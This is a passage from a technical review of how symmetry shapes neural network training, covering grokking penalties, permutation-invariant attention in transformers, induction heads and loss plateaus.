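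Hwang and Park also added the violations to the training loss as penalties. This made networks generalise sooner in all three types of task, and it helped more than penalties that favour low-dimensional embeddings. In a separate test, a two-layer perceptron trained on 80 per cent of the addition table generalised without weight decay, and did so up to 100 times faster with the penalties. Power and colleagues had already found that a transformer could generalise without weight decay. But the perceptron test used much more data than the main experiments, and larger training sets usually shorten the delay anyway.

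The penalties can speed up learning because they let answers in the training set determine held-out entries. If the training set contains 2 + 3 = 5, 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 4 = 9, associativity implies that 2 + 7 = 9, even if that entry is missing. Commutativity determines any missing entry a + b when b + a is present. The faster training shows that these identities are useful information, but it does not show that ordinary networks are slow because they have not yet learned them.

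The two identities also have different consequences for critical points. Commutativity is a symmetry that acts on the weights. Swapping all the weights applied to the first input with those applied to the second swaps the network's scores for (a, b) and (b, a). The loss stays the same if the training set contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b). The fixed subspace consists of networks that apply the same weights to both inputs, and symmetric criticality applies there.

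Associativity, (ab)c = a(bc), relates four table entries and uses the answers to two of them as inputs to the other two. No relabelling of inputs and outputs turns one side of the identity into the other, so associativity has no corresponding change of weights, and we cannot derive a fixed subspace or a critical point from it.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, write the difference as equations. They describe a multiplication rule by numbers C_ijk, where C_ijk is the amount of basis element k in the product of basis elements i and j. The rule is commutative if

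C_ijk = C_jik for all i, j and k,

which only swaps two indices. It is associative if

Σ_k C_ijk C_klm = Σ_k C_ikm C_jlk for all i, j, l and m.

This second condition contains products of entries of C, so it is a quadratic constraint on the rule, not a permutation of its entries.

Associativity helps explain why group tasks have relabelling symmetries. Multiplying a by g on the left and b by h on the right changes the answer from ab to (ga)(bh), which by associativity equals g(ab)h. These relabellings act on the weights, but associativity itself does not. One could test whether a network has acquired this symmetry in modular addition by comparing its score for answer c on (a, b) with its score for c + s + t on (a + s, b + t). Hwang and Park's associativity measure instead tests whether the network's answers are consistent with one another, so a fall in that measure is not evidence that the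 weights have reached or left a symmetric critical point.

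## Transformers trained on interchangeable tokens

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers. In many synthetic tasks, like copying a sequence, the tokens are interchangeable, so permuting the vocabulary doesn't change the task. A vocabulary of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion permutations, whereas addition modulo p has p² relabellings. A network learning modular addition has to move away from the parameter settings that all relabellings preserve before it can learn anything. But a transformer with interchangeable tokens can sometimes learn its whole task while staying within the settings that all permutations preserve.

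### Matrices that treat every token alike

Suppose the network represents each token by a one-hot vector. To determine how much one position draws on another, an attention head computes a score xᵀAy from their tokens x and y, where the matrix A combines the head's query and key weights. Softmax attention turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average over the positions.

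Relabelling the tokens with a permutation matrix P changes A into PAPᵀ. The fixed subspace therefore contains the matrices that satisfy PA = AP for every P. If P moves token i to σ(i), this condition means that the entry A_ij equals the entry in row σ(i) and column σ(j). Swapping two tokens shows that their diagonal entries are equal, so the whole diagonal has one value. Some permutation also moves any pair of distinct tokens onto any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries are equal too. This is the same form as the ReLU student's most symmetric weights:

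A = aI + b(E − I),

where E is the matrix of ones.

The score is a if the two tokens are the same and b if they differ. Such a head can test whether tokens are equal, but it cannot treat any particular token differently from the rest. Gradient flow that starts in the fixed subspace therefore changes only two numbers per matrix, however large the vocabulary.

The same method works for positions. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) gave each position a one-hot code with a random index and a random sign, and redrew the codes throughout training. Flipping the sign of one code reverses the sign of its off-diagonal entries in A, so a matrix unchanged by both the permutations and the flips has b = 0. They used this symmetry in their proof that gradient descent learns the task.

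### Graph search with eight numbers

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analysed a two-layer transformer that learns depth-first search. The network reads a list of a directed graph's edges and explores the graph one node at a time. At each step it should move to an unvisited child of the current node, or back to the parent if there is none. The node names are arbitrary, and the training loss averages over all N! ways to assign them.

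Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer and the value weights by hand and trained four N × N attention matrices in the second layer. In the fixed subspace each matrix has two free numbers, so for N = 16 the problem shrinks from 1,024 weights to eight. After a short initial phase, three quantities determine most of the network's choices:

- f, which an edge from the current node adds to the score of the node it leads to;
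- v, which each earlier visit to that node subtracts;
- r, which the parent of the current node receives.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that, under gradient flow from a suitable symmetric start, f and v grow like 2 ln t and r grows like ln t. The odds of choosing an unvisited child over the parent therefore grow in proportion to t. If there are no unvisited children, the odds of choosing the parent over an unrelated node usually grow at the same rate. The training graphs all had the same shape, but the trained network chose a valid move in all 64,325 test states from 300 random graphs.

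The training loss cannot reach zero in this subspace. When a node has several unvisited children, the training example moves to one of them, but the network must give them all the same score. With eight children to visit in turn, the loss over the 18 training steps cannot fall below ln 8! ≈ 10.6. The network may already be choosing valid moves when its loss levels off near this value. Ma and Sojoudi therefore also measured a loss that counts any valid move as correct, and this loss approaches zero.

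The experiment also produced a long delay unrelated to symmetry breaking. Test accuracy was 91 per cent at t = 100 but did not reach 100 per cent until t ≈ 20,000. The remaining errors occurred at nodes that had both an unvisited child and an edge back to their parent. At these nodes the parent's score is f − v + r, and the unvisited child scores higher only once v exceeds r. Both quantities grow logarithmically, so this takes a long time. The eight-number equations, whose solution never leaves the fixed subspace, give the same accuracy curve. A plateau in accuracy followed by an improvement therefore does not by itself show that the weights have escaped from a symmetric saddle.

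### Induction heads and the choice of symmetric solution

An induction head finds earlier places in a sequence where the context resembled the current one, and uses the tokens that followed to predict the next token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) studies this circuit in two-layer transformers. Each sequence came from its own random rule, which set the probabilities of the next token based on the previous k tokens, and the network had to infer the rule from the sequence. Permuting the vocabulary leaves the distribution of rules unchanged, so the loss is symmetric under these permutations.

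They proved that gradient flow preserves this symmetry in a transformer without hidden layers between its attention layers. If the first layer also copies the k previous tokens to each position, the second layer's attention matrix consists of blocks, each comparing a token from the current context with a token from an earlier one. For k = 2 and five tokens, the matrix has 225 entries in nine blocks, and the symmetry reduces these to 18 independent numbers. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so only nine of the 18 affect the attention.

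D'Angelo and colleagues' construction uses only two parameters, β₁ and β₂. An earlier position gets a factor e^β₁ if its most recent context token matches that of the current position, and e^β₂ if the older token matches. Very large values give a predictor that counts only exact matches. With smaller values, partial matches also count, and setting both to zero gives the overall token frequencies. All these predictors lie in the fixed subspace, so the theorem does not determine which one training will reach.

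When contexts that ended in the same token had related probabilities, the trained networks gave more weight to matches on the most recent token. D'Angelo and colleagues explain why this is plausible but leave the optimal values open. Their trained matrices had the predicted blocks, close to multiples of the identity, even though the team trained with Adam instead of gradient flow. This agrees with the symmetry argument, but it does not show that the weights stayed in the fixed subspace throughout training, because a good solution would have these blocks anyway.

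*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a similar reduction for a related network that starts with all its weights at zero. Training then stays within a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the size of the weight matrices. Weights trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent ended up with the predicted structure.

Starting everything at zero can preserve too much symmetry. In D'Angelo and colleagues' network, the first-layer heads are interchangeable, like hidden units. If they start identical, with identical connections to the rest of the network, they cannot learn to copy tokens from different distances. The theorem avoids this problem by leaving the positional weights unrestricted, so they can differ between heads from the start. Learning the task then breaks the symmetry between heads but preserves the symmetry between tokens.

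### When the weights have to leave the fixed subspace

On a symmetric task, a predictor can treat all tokens alike and still achieve the lowest possible loss. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so averaging a predictor's scores over all relabellings of the tokens, after undoing each relabelling in the output, cannot raise the average loss. Whether weights in the fixed subspace can compute such a predictor depends on the architecture.

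One-hot tokens are enough for copying, comparing and graph search. Most transformers instead store a learned vector for each token, and relabelling the tokens permutes these vectors. As in modular addition, all the vectors are equal in the fixed subspace, so the network cannot even copy a token.

Such a network can still treat tokens alike by placing their vectors equally far apart. Relabelling the tokens then rotates or reflects the set of vectors. Without layer normalisation, a matching change in the rest of the network can undo this. Similarly, in modular addition, swapping hidden units can undo a shift of their waves. However, N equidistant vectors need at least N − 1 dimensions, so a network with fewer dimensions has to place some tokens closer together than others. D'Angelo and colleagues' standard transformer had 64 dimensions for five tokens and learned the same attention pattern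 as their one-hot network.

Under this theory, a one-hot network that starts in the fixed subspace may therefore have no vocabulary symmetry to break, and so no plateau from this cause. But a network with learned vectors that start almost equal should spend some time near the loss of uniform guessing, while it cannot tell tokens apart.

### Loss plateaus in small transformers

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examined plateaus in small transformers on seven algorithmic tasks. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers from 1 to 16 and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The network has one attention layer with a single head, followed by a layer of hidden units. It uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, because softmax can slow learning by making gradients very small. Each training step uses 256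 new sequences, so there is no fixed training set to memorise and the plateau is not a case of grokking.

During the plateau, the network often solves the easier part of a task:

| Task | Output during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Sums of neighbouring numbers | First output correct |
| Running sums | First output correct |
| Reordering a sequence as instructed | Right items in the wrong order |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Leading digit (0 or 1) correct |
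| Counting how often each item occurs | One token repeated |

The other two tasks, copying and reversing a sequence, had very brief plateaus even though their tokens are fully interchangeable, so vocabulary symmetry alone does not predict a long plateau.

In the main task, the outputs became repetitive within about 50 steps, with some 80 per cent of output tokens the same as the next one. The hidden vectors at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu found a similar collapse in the early training of large language models. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

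Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention, in absolute value, that went to the positions needed for each answer. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely changed.

To test whether slow attention learning caused the plateau, they changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention at the right positions by 10 from the start made training converge sooner and reduced the peak similarity to about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau and the repetition. The plateau largely disappeared when they gave a new network the trained embeddings, query weights and key weights and froze them. It remained when they supplied the trained hidden layer or the trained embeddings without the attention weights. These interventions are good evidence that learning where to attend is the bottleneck, but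 they do not explain why this learning is slow.

### Is the plateau near a symmetric critical point?

No measurement shows that it is. Gopalani and Hu did not report the size of the gradient, the curvature of the loss or the distance from any symmetric setting. But their results count against the most obvious candidates.

The main task is symmetric under only 16 of the possible relabellings of its numbers, those that multiply every number by the same nonzero factor modulo 17. In the subspace of weights that these relabellings leave unchanged, all the nonzero numbers have the same embedding, so the network could not copy the first input. The actual network copies it correctly during the plateau, so it is not in that subspace.

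Another candidate is the point where all query and key weights are zero. It is symmetric because flipping the signs of both sets of weights leaves the attention scores unchanged. With linear attention, though, zero weights would stop information from passing between positions, and the network must already be using attention to copy the first input.

The transformer's plateau is also unlikely to be the kind Saad and Solla described, in which interchangeable hidden units have not yet specialised. Supplying a trained hidden layer did not remove the plateau, and with a single head there are no heads to swap. The network could still be near a less symmetric critical point, for example one that a relabelling leaves unchanged only if the hidden vectors are also rotated.

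The closest evidence comes from *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), which studies a task similar to that of D'Angelo and colleagues. A k-gram predictor counts which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the last k − 1 tokens in the sequence. The transformer's test loss plateaued at about the losses of such predictors whose contexts were too short. A theorem shows that weight settings implementing these predictors are nearly critical, with a gradient that tends to zero as the weights and the sequence length go to infinity.

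This connects a transformer plateau to near-critical points much more directly than the repeated outputs do. It still relies on matching loss values, and different weights can have the same loss. A k-gram predictor also treats all tokens alike for every k, so the network can move from a shorter context to a longer one without its predictions breaking the vocabulary symmetry. Vocabulary symmetry therefore does not explain how the network leaves a plateau, even if each plateau is near a saddle.

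*A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (2026) uses symmetry to study degenerate critical points of a toy transformer with one layer and one head. The calculation is about which critical points exist and does not address whether training passes near them.

### Imposing the symmetry during training

Ordinary training can produce weights that look irregular but carry out a symmetric computation. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to classify a point, given 64 labelled examples as input. Each point had seven features and belonged to one of three classes. Neither the order of the features nor the names of the classes mattered.

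Some networks were trained normally. In others, every layer imposed the symmetry by randomly permuting the features and the class labels, applying attention, and then undoing the permutation. The result depends on the random draw unless the weight matrix commutes with the permutations, so training favours matrices that commute.

The constrained networks, trained with Adam from random weights, learned weights that nearly commuted with the permutations. Lutz and colleagues could replace the 100 entries of each matrix with four distinct values without losing accuracy. They could also remove the permutations after training. In the block for the class labels, the two values were close to those of I − E/3, which subtracts the average over the three classes.

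The block for the features was close to a multiple of the identity, which is simpler than permutation symmetry requires. This is because rotating all the features also leaves the task's distribution unchanged, and only multiples of the identity commute with every rotation.

The unconstrained networks had no visible structure in their weights, but they behaved almost identically to the constrained ones. The probabilities that the two kinds of network gave to the right class, averaged over five runs, agreed closely (R² above 0.98). A network can use different coordinates from layer to layer and still compute a symmetric function, so the distance between its weights and the fixed subspace is a poor measure of how symmetric its behaviour is. A search for symmetric critical points would have to allow for changes of coordinates that leave the network's output unchanged.

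These experiments show that training can reach the fixed subspace from a random start if the procedure penalises departures from it, but not that ordinary training tends towards it. Lutz and colleagues leave open the question of when a transformer needs to break symmetry to solve a problem.

### Random starts, small batches and Adam

Random initial weights are far from the fixed subspace. Matrices of the form aI + b(E − I) span only two of the N² dimensions, so a random 16 × 16 matrix has on average less than 1 per cent of its squared length in that subspace. The theorems of Ma and Sojoudi and of D'Angelo and colleagues do not cover training from such a start.

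A finite sample of relabellings also breaks the symmetry. Ma and Sojoudi tested this by starting in the fixed subspace and using only 128 random relabellings per step. Two of the four matrices left the subspace, with up to 90 per cent of their Frobenius norm lying outside it, but later returned to within 0.06 per cent. With at least 8,192 relabellings per step, the matrices stayed within 3 per cent throughout. The return suggests that the subspace attracts nearby weights in this task, but symmetry does not guarantee this.

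When Ma and Sojoudi started with every entry of the four matrices equal, the contributions to the parent's score cancelled exactly, and a ReLU received an input of zero. Common software sets the ReLU's slope to zero there, so in exact arithmetic the part of the network that returns to the parent never started learning. Noise from rounding errors or random sampling was enough to make it start learning.

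Adam preserves permutation symmetry when the gradient is exact, but it can lead to a different symmetric solution than gradient flow does. In one of Ma and Sojoudi's matrices with N = 16, gradient flow moves each diagonal entry 15 times as fast as each off-diagonal entry, and in the opposite direction. Adam would largely remove this difference in speed. With small batches, the gradients of equivalent entries differ by chance, so Adam scales their updates by different amounts. Adam also does not preserve rotation symmetry, so the exact argument does not cover the rotation symmetry in Lutz and colleagues' task, even though their trained weights nearly had it.
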